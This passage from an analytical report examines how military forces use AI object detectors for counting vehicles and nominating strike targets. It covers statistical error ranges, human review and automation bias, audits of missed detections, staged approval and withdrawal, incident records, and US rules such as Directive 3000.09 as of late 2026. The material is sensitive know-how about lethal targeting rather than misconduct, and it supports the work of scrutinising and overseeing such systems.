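It also matters whether a guarantee applies to an average over images or an average over objects. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025), which introduced the method that Taylor's team started from, distinguishes the two. Suppose nine images show one truck each and a tenth shows 91, and the detector finds the nine single trucks but only half of the 91. The average share missed per image is 5%, but the detector has missed about 45% of the trucks. The paper adds that guarantees per object implicitly treat the objects in one image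 as independent, an assumption that fails for trucks under the same cloud.

A valid range can also be too wide to use. *As easy as 1, 2... 4?* (2019) tested counting software on medical images, and the models' ranges contained only 9% to 61% of the true counts. Calibration corrected many of the ranges. For one model, whose average count was 25, it raised the share from 46% to 96%, but the average width grew from about 3 to 102.

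### Prediction-powered inference

Both methods so far carry a correction from labelled images to a new one. An analyst who wants the total for a collection already in hand, such as yesterday's images of a whole province, can avoid this by labelling a random sample of that collection. Prediction-powered inference combines the sample with the machine counts for all the images:

estimated total = machine total + number of images × average (human count − machine count) in the sample

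Suppose the machine counts 8,000 vehicles in 1,000 images. People check 50 images chosen at random and find an average of 1.5 more vehicles per image than the machine did. Over 1,000 images that adds 1,500 vehicles, so the corrected estimate is 9,500. If the difference between the human and machine counts has a standard deviation of 3 vehicles per image, the 90% range is about plus or minus 700. If the human counts have a standard deviation of 8 vehicles per image, an estimate based on those 50 counts alone would have a 90% range of about plus or minus 1,900.

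This works even with a poor detector, which only makes the range wider. The miss rate can also vary, because if it snowed over half the province, about half the sample will show snow. But the images people label must be chosen at random. If analysts label the clearest ones, the correction will be too small. *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* (2026) examines a harder case, in which nearby places resemble one another and some are more likely to be labelled than others.

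*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists satellite environmental monitoring among the method's main uses, because field surveys are expensive and predictions are available almost everywhere. In the experiments of *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025), ranges that combined predictions with labelled samples were valid and narrower than ranges from the labelled samples alone. Treating the predictions as true gave estimates that clustered tightly around a wrong value. More images would not have corrected this, because they reduce random error but not the detector's bias. Newer variants narrow the ranges a little further. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) reports ranges 9% narrower than an established version's for deforestation in the Amazon, with 800 labelled samples.

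*DISCount* (Perez, Maji and Sheldon, 2023) is the closest published test to a military count. Its related method has people check mainly the images where the detector reports many objects, then multiplies the machine total by the average ratio of human to machine count. It was tested on buildings damaged by the 2018 tsunami in Palu, Indonesia, and on flocks of birds in weather radar. The detectors' totals were off by 136% and 149%. Checking a sample reduced the error to 20% with a ninth to a twelfth of the labelling effort that simple random sampling needed, partly because confirming a box is quicker than drawing one.

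The ranges were less reliable than the totals. In the bird data, ranges meant to contain the true count 95% of the time did so at most about 80% of the time. Perez and colleagues explain that a few images with extreme ratios can dominate the result, and a small sample often contains none of them.

They also tested a correction that, like the agency's, carries old labels forward. They fitted it to 15 days of data from one year at each radar station and applied it to other years, but checking fewer than ten new samples per station gave better results. *Combining imperfect automated annotations* (Chang, Hart and colleagues, 2016) had found a similar obstacle in image surveys of marine life, where software error rates varied from place to place and were correlated between images. A correction from one depot may therefore fail at the next, and 20 images taken in a row may give much less information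 than 20 independent ones.

Sampling by machine count would never select an image in which the detector reports nothing, so Perez and colleagues suggest adding a small amount to every machine count. Suppose 50 trucks stand under trees, the detector reports none of them, and the software adds 0.1 to that image's count in a total of 1,000. The chance that a sample of 50 images includes that one is still only about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of samples, the estimate leaves out all 50 trucks and the error range does not account for them. Analysts can reduce this risk by reserving part of the sample for images with a machine count of zero.

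## Checks by human analysts

Checking a random sample can correct a total, but a commander about to act on a single detection needs to know whether that detection is right. Armed forces usually have an analyst review the detection and accept or reject it. This check depends on the analyst catching errors, and analysts can miss a large share of them even when they review every detection.

### What a review does to 118 flags

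The detector in the earlier example flagged 118 of 10,000 vehicles, and 18 of those flags were correct. Suppose a reviewer keeps 95% of the correct flags and rejects 90% of the false ones:

correct flags kept = 95% of 18 ≈ 17.1

false flags kept = 10% of 100 = 10

share of the remaining list that is right = 17.1 / 27.1 ≈ 63%

A reviewer who rejects only half of the false flags leaves 50 of them, and only about 25% of the flags still on the list are then correct. Both reviewers looked at every flag, so both would satisfy a rule that requires only "human review".

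The effect of a review is easiest to see in odds:

odds after review = odds before × (share of correct flags kept / share of false flags kept)

Before review, the odds that a flag is correct are 18 to 100, or 0.18. The careful reviewer multiplies these odds by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, and the other reviewer multiplies them by 1.9. Rejecting half the flags at random leaves the odds unchanged, so a high rejection rate is not evidence of a good review.

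Given the harm assumed earlier for each type of error, correct flags must outnumber false ones by 50 to one to justify a strike. A single review would have to multiply the odds that a flag is correct by about 280, which means rejecting 99.7% of the false flags while keeping 95% of the correct ones. Few analysts could do that from the video the detector has already processed, so a strike would need other intelligence as well. The review also can't add the two hostile vehicles that the detector failed to flag. About 17 of the 20 hostile vehicles in the region would remain on the list after the review.

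### How many analysts a check needs

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Checking 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each takes 500 hours. To finish within a day, about 63 analysts would each have to work an eight-hour shift. A targeting cell of about 20 people, like the one Probasco describes, would have just under ten minutes for each target if everyone spent an eight-hour shift only on these checks.

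The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour is far more demanding. If each decision took 30 minutes, meeting that goal would require 500 analysts working at once. In a cell of 20, each analyst would have 72 seconds per decision, although some of those decisions dismiss a target and may need less time.

Analysts can save time by sorting the flags first. Suppose 80 of the 100 false flags are obvious mistakes, such as a rock or a bus, and take 15 seconds each to dismiss. If the other 38 flags on the list take 30 minutes each, the whole list takes just over 19 hours, compared with 59 hours if every flag got 30 minutes. Sorting doesn't save time on less obvious mistakes, such as the lorry with irrigation pipes, which would still need the full 30 minutes. An analyst in a hurry might also dismiss a real launcher under a tarpaulin in 15 seconds.

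### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

A reviewer can accept a wrong output (automation bias) or reject a correct one (algorithm aversion). According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the *Vincennes* made the second error in 1988, when they rejected the ship's combat system's correct identification of an aircraft as a civilian airliner.

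Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people change their minds. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents looked at ten pictures of aircraft with some identifying features hidden, and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They were told that the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and that this source had been extensively tested or was still in testing.

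People switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the chance of switching was 20% among people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25% among those who knew a little more, and fell to 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

These rates measure influence rather than error, because they include switches to the right answer. The average respondent correctly identified 2.65 of five aircraft in practice rounds without time pressure, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who perform that close to chance have good reason to take advice. Respondents with perfect practice scores switched less often and gave more weight to how thoroughly the AI had been tested. They changed their answer about 20% of the time for an AI described as extensively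 tested and 16% for one still in testing, whereas respondents with low scores hardly distinguished between the two. Analysts who can do the task without AI may therefore make better use of its test results.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to work out the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

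The paper also reports that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, but these rates may be high largely because of how it counts rejections. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there would have been about 519 easier rounds with AI advice, and the paper's total is 516. That total therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected right advice.

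The finding on wrong advice is more solid. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain it, but they can't prove this because the cadets were also much better at the task to begin with (77% correct in practice, against 52%) and took the survey three years later. The experiment also didn't test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning, which is closer to what happened before the Minab strike.

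*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports that 32 intelligence analysts, who made 2,544 judgments, became better at telling real images from generated ones after training. Spotting a wrong label on a real image is a related but different skill.

Better detectors may make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. For example, a reviewer who rejects 90% of a detector's 100 false flags leaves ten on the final list. If a new version of the detector produces only 50 false flags, but the reviewer comes to trust it and rejects only half of them, 25 remain.

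### Rare targets and long shifts

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an early experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* examines the same problem in moving displays, which are closer to video. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%. In the region with 20 hostile vehicles among 10,000, the share is 0.2%.

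Boredom may be a large part of the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most of the misses to wandering attention.

Cueing should reduce this problem, because 15% of the flagged vehicles are hostile. Later in the process, however, the reviewer is looking for errors, which are rare. If 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, the error rate is only 2%. A reviewer who misses 30% of errors would let six wrong targets through, compared with one or two at a miss rate of 7%. Nobody has shown that the laboratory rates apply to target lists, but a reviewer who has just approved 49 good targets in a row will probably be less suspicious of the 50th.

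Highlighting a candidate doesn't necessarily stop analysts from missing more targets when targets are rare, because they still have to decide whether the candidate is a target. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people had to pick the item that most resembled the target. They missed rare targets no more often than common ones when this was their only task, but more often when they also had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target.

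Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 trained military personnel who do similar work for a living. Over about 24 hours without sleep, the participants searched sonar images of the sea floor for threats in four sessions of up to three hours each. In three of the sessions, software circled possible targets, and the participants accepted or rejected each circle. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, at rates similar to those of systems in service.

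The study defines two measures that any force could apply to its own analysts. Misuse is the share of wrong cues that a person accepts, and disuse is the share of correct cues that a person rejects. The careful reviewer of the 118 flags has a misuse rate of 10% and a disuse rate of 5%.

Accuracy with the cues held steady through the night, but participants trusted the software less, and their confidence became a less reliable sign of whether they were right. In this kind of work, commanders use the operator's confidence to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object, so a tired operator who gives the right answer can still mislead them about how certain it is. The only session without the cues took place in the morning or early evening, so the study doesn't show how tired operators would have done without them, or whether the cues kept accuracy up.

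### What the screen shows

Reviewers can also stop using the machine, as American operators in Somalia did with Maven's flickering, error-prone early version. Their reaction is consistent with *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, an experiment on simulated mine detection. When the software produced many false alarms, participants were worse at telling mines from other objects, and less confident, than when they had no software. Telling them the false-alarm rate kept their readiness to report a mine more stable, so a display should include the measured rate for the day's conditions, if there is one.

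A marker drawn as a filled blob, like the one considered in Somalia, can hide a weapon, and any bold marker can draw attention away from everything else. The U.S. Army's *Researchers help Soldiers find targets with augmented reality* (2021) gives the example of a soldier who sees a strongly highlighted person and overlooks a second one whom the software missed. The researchers proposed fainter highlighting and tested whether people can see it in changing light, but the article gives no figure for how many more people soldiers would notice with it.

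The marker also has to be in the right place. Graybeal, an engineering psychologist who worked for the Army, describes an experiment in which soldiers searched scenes with accurate cues, with cues some distance from the threat, and with no cues. The cues helped substantially, but misplaced ones had negative effects. A drone's detector could cause the same problem if its boxes lagged behind the video and appeared behind the moving vehicles.

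Showing analysts the detector's other candidate classes might also help. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an imagined officer guarding a camp, whose screen shows people moving nearby. The system gives similar confidence to "playing" and "running" and somewhat less to "digging", and from this the officer recognises children at play. In the example of the farmer's lorry, a display with "rocket launcher 0.72, truck 0.68" would have given the analyst a reason to look for pipes. The officer example is only a scenario, though, and a reviewer with 72 seconds may not read past the first class.

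A good display can also reveal what people have missed, as when Maven's software found the person hiding in the bushes in Somalia. In an interview carried in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson says American forces were about to target a farmer walking across a field. People took about 40 seconds to notice him, while the software had detected him very quickly. The forces called off the strike in time, but her account doesn't make clear whether the detection prompted anyone to look. Both stories are selected successes, but they are a good reason to use the software's detections to check human judgments, as well as the reverse.

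### Three of six decisions in Maven, and the reports on Lavender

The number of human checks in the process has fallen. When Manson reported on the Maven Smart System in 2023 and 2024, its developers counted six points in the cycle leading to an attack where a person was involved. She told Hendrix that the system was helping computers replace people at three of them, and that at one the person's role was becoming supervisory. That left two or three points where people did the work themselves, including the commander's final decision to strike. American leaders often promise that a human will always be "in the loop", but Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Manson thinks implies something more like supervision.

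A process with fewer checks can let through no more errors than before if each check catches more. Suppose six checks each catch 30% of the errors that reach them, independently of one another. About 12% of errors get through, because 0.7⁶ is about 0.12. To match that rate, three checks would each have to catch just over half. But the remaining reviewers may catch fewer errors than before if they assume that the computer has already done the checking.

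The best-known claims about hasty review concern Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, rather than counting objects in video. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing interviews with intelligence officers, that reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and that the system was known to be wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

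Kahn and colleagues also write in a footnote that the reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. More analysts would help if reviewers had too little time, but if commanders had accepted a 10% error rate, a longer review to the same standard would still let many of the errors through.

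If the reported figures are right and the system lists 1,000 people, 100 of them are listed wrongly. At 20 seconds each, one analyst could check the whole list in less than six hours. But checking only whether each target is a man would catch only the women among those 100. Similarly, an analyst who confirmed only that the box contained a large lorry would pass the farmer's lorry. To catch these errors, a reviewer has to look for evidence that would be different if the machine were wrong.

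### Ways to organise a review

Several designs could make a review more likely to catch errors. The table shows the estimated extra work each would add for 1,000 targets a day, beyond the 21 analysts needed for the basic 30-minute check. The times are invented, and a force should replace them with its own.

| Design | Extra time | Extra analysts at work round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst classifies the object before seeing the machine's answer | 10 minutes per target | 7 |
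| Second reader checks every target independently | 30 minutes per target | 21 |
| Managers plant 50 known errors a day | 30 minutes per planted error | 1 |
| Analyst watches the raw video around each detection | 10 minutes per target | 7 |
| Analyst records reasons | 2 minutes per target | 1 to 2 |
| Reviewer has the power to stop a strike | None | None, but some strikes wait |

An analyst who classifies an object before seeing the detector's label can't copy the label. The two aircraft surveys had everyone work in this order, so they can't show whether it leads to fewer errors than seeing the label first. They do show that it helps measure the detector's influence. If the system stores the analyst's first answer, managers can count how often the analyst changed it after seeing the label and how often the change was correct.

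Even when the label is hidden, analysts can infer it if they know that the detector flagged every vehicle they see. Mixing in 118 vehicles that the detector did not flag would prevent that, but it would double the work and reduce the share of hostile vehicles from 15% to under 8%. Analysts may miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer.

A second reader who is as good as the careful reviewer and makes independent mistakes would raise the share of correct flags on the list from 63% to about 94%, leaving 16 correct flags and one false one. Sending the second reader only the 27 flags that the first accepted takes less than a quarter of the work of a full second review. But some errors come from the image itself. If five of the ten remaining false flags look like launchers in every frame, the second reader will accept them too, and only about 75% of the flags on the list will be correct.

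Becker and colleagues cite one study in which using two searchers reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it didn't. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes the unsuccessful study as one where two people worked together on the same search. Two analysts at one screen may influence each other, so the second should work separately and not know the first one's answer.

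Planted errors have the best experimental support. Airports already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage, tell screeners at once when they have found one, and use the results to decide who needs more training. Becker and colleagues tested the idea with students who searched for letters. In one experiment, 32 people found 68.0% of the real targets when no targets were planted and 75.6% when some were, and false alarms did not rise significantly. Eye tracking showed that planting targets led people to look sooner at items that resembled them, but not to inspect more items.

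In another experiment, people searched for two letters, and when all the planted targets were of one letter, they found no more of the other. A force that plants only decoy tanks should therefore not expect its analysts to get better at noticing a school. It would have to plant cases that could lead to the mistakes it most fears, such as lorries with pipes and civilian buildings with outdated military labels. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which bursts of frequent targets did increase false alarms, so managers should measure those too.

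Planted errors also measure how well analysts catch mistakes. If analysts catch 45 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%. A planted target could reach a firing unit, so the software has to remove it from the list whatever the analyst decides, and someone has to test that it does.

Watching the raw video lets an analyst see what the detector left out, such as the pipes, the children or the seconds when two pickups passed under a bridge. The case for requiring it comes mostly from incidents like Kabul, where the footage showed a child about two minutes before the launch. But analysts can watch the video and still miss things. In experiments that Becker and colleagues review, an eye tracker showed searchers which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, and they still missed as many rare targets as they did without it. A forced delay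 before answering didn't solve the problem either. Requiring analysts to answer a specific question, such as "what is on the back of the lorry?", is therefore likely to work better than requiring them to keep the video open for ten minutes.

When analysts record their reasons, it is possible to find out later why a check failed. There is only indirect evidence that recording reasons improves the decision itself. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the best defences against automation bias make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently, while simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Requiring analysts to answer "What evidence other than the detector supports this label?" on a form follows that advice. If they are given a free-text box instead, they could soon start copying "confirmed on video" from one target to the next.

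These checks can prevent a wrongful strike only if the reviewer has the power to stop it. The farmer survived because someone could still call off the attack. This power matters most when there are more targets than the analysts can handle. If they can check only 800 of 1,000 targets in the time available, the other 200 will be attacked unchecked if silence counts as consent, but will wait if every attack needs explicit approval. Psychological research that Kahn and colleagues cite has found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, so a reviewer may find it easier to let an attack on a doubtful target go ahead by staying silent than to approve it.

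In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification system of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn write that the units' practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely. Requiring explicit approval takes time and will sometimes let a real target escape. Commanders can weigh that loss beforehand with the same cost ratio they use to set the threshold for a strike.

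## Approving, monitoring and withdrawing a system

A reviewer's approval covers one target. Someone also has to approve the software for a particular use, and withdraw it if it stops performing as it did in tests. A force that approves it in steps can learn from uses where errors do little harm before relying on it for dangerous ones.

### Approval in four steps

The software first runs in shadow mode, processing live video while analysts work as usual and nobody who makes decisions sees its output. Testers later compare its reports with carefully labelled video. This trial shows how the software performs with the force's own cameras, radio links and weather. It can't show how analysts will behave once the software draws boxes on their screens, so the force also needs to compare analysts working with and without it.

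The table sets out the steps for a detector used to monitor vehicle depots that finds 80% of the vehicles. The limits are invented, and other uses need different limits.

| Step | Evidence required first | Conditions covered | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with no effect on decisions | Results from places, a season and a sensor kept out of training | Wherever the force wants test data | Head of testing |
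| Cueing | At most 48 misses among 200 independent vehicles, and analysts who miss no more with the software than without it | The trial's terrain, season, camera, height, software version and threshold | The unit's senior intelligence officer |
| Counts reported with ranges | On 50 newly labelled images, at least 41 of the 90% ranges contain the true count | The same, at sites with labelled images | The officer who releases the reports |
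| Support for target nomination | 150 independently checked trial nominations with none wrong, separate results for civilian scenes, and a legal review | The same, for named classes of target, with a second source for each target | The commander who approves strikes |

A detector that misses 30% of vehicles would pass the cueing test less than 5% of the time, while one that misses 20% would pass about 93% of the time. In the last step, if all 150 nominations are correct, staff can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the system's nominations are wrong, which matches the 98% bar used earlier for a strike. Staff would have to collect those 150 nominations without attacking anything.

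The person who signs an approval should be accountable for the use it covers. Testers who work for neither the vendor nor the unit should report the evidence separately, because a commander who wants the tool may read a weak result generously. Each approval also needs an end date. A system that loses its approval for one step can often return to an earlier step, so a unit can stop using its counts without switching it off.

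### Looking for what the software missed

Once the software is in use, analysts reject some of its flags every day, which gives a running estimate of precision but almost no information about misses. Suppose recall falls from 90% to 50% for the detector that flagged 118 of 10,000 vehicles. It now flags 10 of the 20 hostile vehicles and the same 100 harmless ones, so the share of correct flags falls from 15% to 9%. But the share would also be 9% if recall had stayed at 90% and the region contained only 11 hostile vehicles, so reviewers who see only the flags cannot tell which has happened.

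To find misses, auditors have to draw footage at random from everything the system processed, including footage with no flags, and have people label it without seeing the machine's boxes. For the depot detector, they might take 50 clips from different days and places, pick one vehicle at random in each, and check whether the system reported it. With a recall of 80%, they would expect it to have found about 40. Suppose it found 33, or 66%:

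standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 5.7 percentage points

shortfall = (80 − 66) / 5.7 ≈ 2.5 standard errors

If recall were still 80%, the system would find 33 or fewer vehicles about 1.4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for its present recall is roughly 52% to 78%. If the force had decided beforehand to suspend the counts at a shortfall of two standard errors (34 vehicles or fewer), it would suspend them on this result.

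Without a suspension, the unit would still correct its counts using a recall of 80%, as it did when snow fell on the depot. It would report about 83 vehicles, plus or minus 7, at a depot that held 100.

The result would have been much weaker if the auditors had taken ten vehicles from each of five clips. With a similarity of 0.2 within each clip, the 50 vehicles would have provided about as much information as 18 independent ones. The same score of 33 out of 50 would have been only 1.5 standard errors short, and the counts would have continued.

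Even with 50 independent vehicles, an audit would fail to trigger a suspension more than half the time if recall had fallen to 70%. Pooling four audits, for 200 vehicles in total, would catch that fall about 90% of the time. A system whose recall had not fallen would still fail a single audit about 3% of the time, so weekly audits would cause one or two needless suspensions a year.

Random sampling works poorly for rare objects. In the region where 20 of 10,000 vehicles are hostile, auditors would have to label about 25,000 vehicles to find 50 hostile ones, which would take 104 hours at 15 seconds each. They could instead park some of their own launchers, or convincing replicas, at recorded places and see how many the system reports. Labellers also can't see a truck under a roof, so an audit that relies on their labels measures recall only for vehicles visible in the video.

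### Suspension and retest

After the failed audit, the unit stops issuing corrected counts and returns to counting by hand, even if that means covering fewer depots. It also has to warn everyone who received a count since the last successful audit, because their plans may still use those counts.

Auditors then sort the 17 missed vehicles by place, weather, camera and time of day. If 12 of them were in snow, the unit could first restore the counts for clear weather, after checking that recall in those conditions is still 80%. The retest needs new vehicles and the full sample of 200. Repeating the small audit until the system passes does not count as a retest, because a detector whose recall had fallen to 70% would have an 81% chance of passing at least one of two such audits.

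Some changes, such as a new region, season, sensor, model version or threshold, should suspend an approval before any audit, because they take the software outside the conditions the approval covers. Even an improvement can make a corrected count wrong. In the car park example, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 raised recall, so a correction fitted at 0.7 would no longer apply. A program can check its own version, threshold, camera, location and date, and block corrected counts when any of them falls outside the approval. People have to watch for other changes, such as new camouflage.

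New versions can now arrive faster than a trial can finish. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025), Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), described a tool that lets units train a model in the field in hours or days instead of months. A depot trial that needs 200 independent vehicles would take 20 days if it collected ten a day. One compromise is to test each new version overnight on the held-out images and let it cue analysts if it passes. The older version still supplies counts and target nominations until the full trial is over.

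### Records for reconstructing an incident

Investigators can explain an error only if the system kept what they need. For a wrongful strike, they would want at least the following.

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| What did the sensor capture? | Original video, with time, camera, position and height |
| What did the software compute? | Model version, threshold, scores for every candidate class, detections below the threshold, and changes of label within a track |
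| What did the analyst see? | The screen as it looked at the time, including any filters |
| What did the analyst check? | First and final answers, time spent, other sources opened, and the date of each source |
| What did the commander approve? | The proposal as worded, the name of the person who approved it, and the time |
| What happened afterwards? | The strike assessment and any correction to the label or database |

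Detections below the threshold help distinguish two kinds of miss. If the software gave a bus a score of 0.65 and the threshold was 0.7, a lower threshold would have shown it, but if the bus has no score, the detector or the imagery was at fault. The dates of the sources would show whether a planner had relied on an outdated record, as at Minab.

Limited storage is a weak reason for not keeping the software's part of these records. Whitworth spoke of millions of detections a day. Five million a day, at a kilobyte each, would take up about 1.8 terabytes a year. The agency already stored more than 290 petabytes in Amazon's cloud, over 100,000 times as much. Video takes far more space, so a force may have to delete it after a fixed period. But if it keeps only flagged clips, nobody can investigate objects the software missed.

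The Pentagon already has a rule of this kind for software development. Since 8 September 2026, software teams that use AI to generate or test code have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule does not cover analysts' use of a detector in the field.

### The rules in force in late 2026

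The main American text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association pointed out that the 2023 version again did not explain the phrase.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out how officials may approve such weapons. Yet a statement of the Pentagon's position quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites the directive for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

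It also leaves out much of the software that produces machine counts, because the Department of Defense excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. A program that counts trucks for an intelligence report is therefore not covered. The same detector is covered if it is part of a weapon system, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes identifying potential targets and cueing them to operators. Such a weapon needs realistic testing but not the senior-level review that most autonomous weapons need.

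The Maven Smart System is harder to classify because staff use it to nominate targets, but it does not fire weapons itself. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from a separate dictionary, which leaves room for argument. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted that, decision-support platforms would come under the directive's testing rules.

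For most autonomous weapons, those rules resemble the staged approval described above. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Before fielding, the officials must also verify that someone is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data and the use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive sets no maximum error rate, but it makes one official responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

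On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. One aim, as quoted by the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or restricted human judgment. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force.

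Unlike the directive, the Pentagon's testing manual and guidebooks also cover AI-enabled systems that are not weapons. But a guide to testing doesn't set how many missed vehicles a unit can accept.

NGA's accreditation programme is the closest thing to an approval process for detectors. It began as a pilot in 2024, and Whitworth linked it to positive identification, the duty to be sure what a target is. He said in DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) that a mistake could lead to an apology on behalf of the nation. According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates the methods and robustness of a programme's model development and test procedures. It is therefore useful evidence that the developers worked carefully, but it does not measure a detector's recall under specific conditions, such as at a particular depot in winter.

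By May 2025, the agency had accredited two models, including one used in its part of Maven. Whitworth promised that the process would be swift and "not like an onerous authority-to-operate", which is the security approval that government software needs. The agency has since invited companies to a 90-day accreditation campaign, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. It isn't clear from the public descriptions whether a new version of a model needs a new accreditation, so a buyer should ask.

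The offices that would do this checking have lost staff. The directive relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to set standards for collecting data after a system is fielded and to judge whether weapons under its oversight have passed realistic tests. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered that office cut to 46 people, about half its earlier size. The cuts to the civilian-harm teams removed many of the people who could have assessed strikes afterwards.

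Congress may change the arrangement again. A Senate committee has acted on both AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Section 917 of the Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority. The organisation that wanted a system in service could then also run the tests used to decide whether it is ready. As of October, the provision was only in the Senate bill and was not law.

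Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), covers AI throughout the armed forces, while the American directive is limited to weapons. NATO's AI strategy of 2021, revised in 2024, commits members to principles that include reliability and traceability but sets no error limits.

### The case for faster fielding

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay also leads to deaths. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," Hegseth said on 30 September 2026, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, gave Congress an example of what a force loses by waiting. He said in *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham* (2026) that combatant commands had reported that in some cases they found objects of interest in as little as a fifth of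 the time it took before.

A Pentagon memo of 28 September set rules for approving counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials must explain any refusal in writing, and they can issue interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a system's safety review for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. For a detector, a new region or season should count as a material change.

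The argument holds in some cases, as an invented example shows. Suppose a drone-warning system saves two lives a month if it works and costs six a month if it doesn't, because soldiers leave their shelters when it shows nothing. Commanders think there is an 80% chance that it works:

average gain in the first month = 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4 lives

| Choice | Average lives saved over a year |
|---|---|
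| Field it now and never check it | 4.8 |
| Test it for a month, then field it only if it works | 17.6 |
| Field it now and withdraw it after a month if audits show that it doesn't work | 18.0 |

Immediate fielding is slightly better than a trial, but only if audits are good enough to expose a bad system within a month. If the system had a 70% chance of working, an average of 0.4 lives would be lost in the first month, and the trial would be the better choice. A force that cuts its testers and auditors while speeding up approvals moves towards the first row. The calculation suits a warning system better than a strike, because the law requires a force to verify each target of a strike, whatever the average gain.

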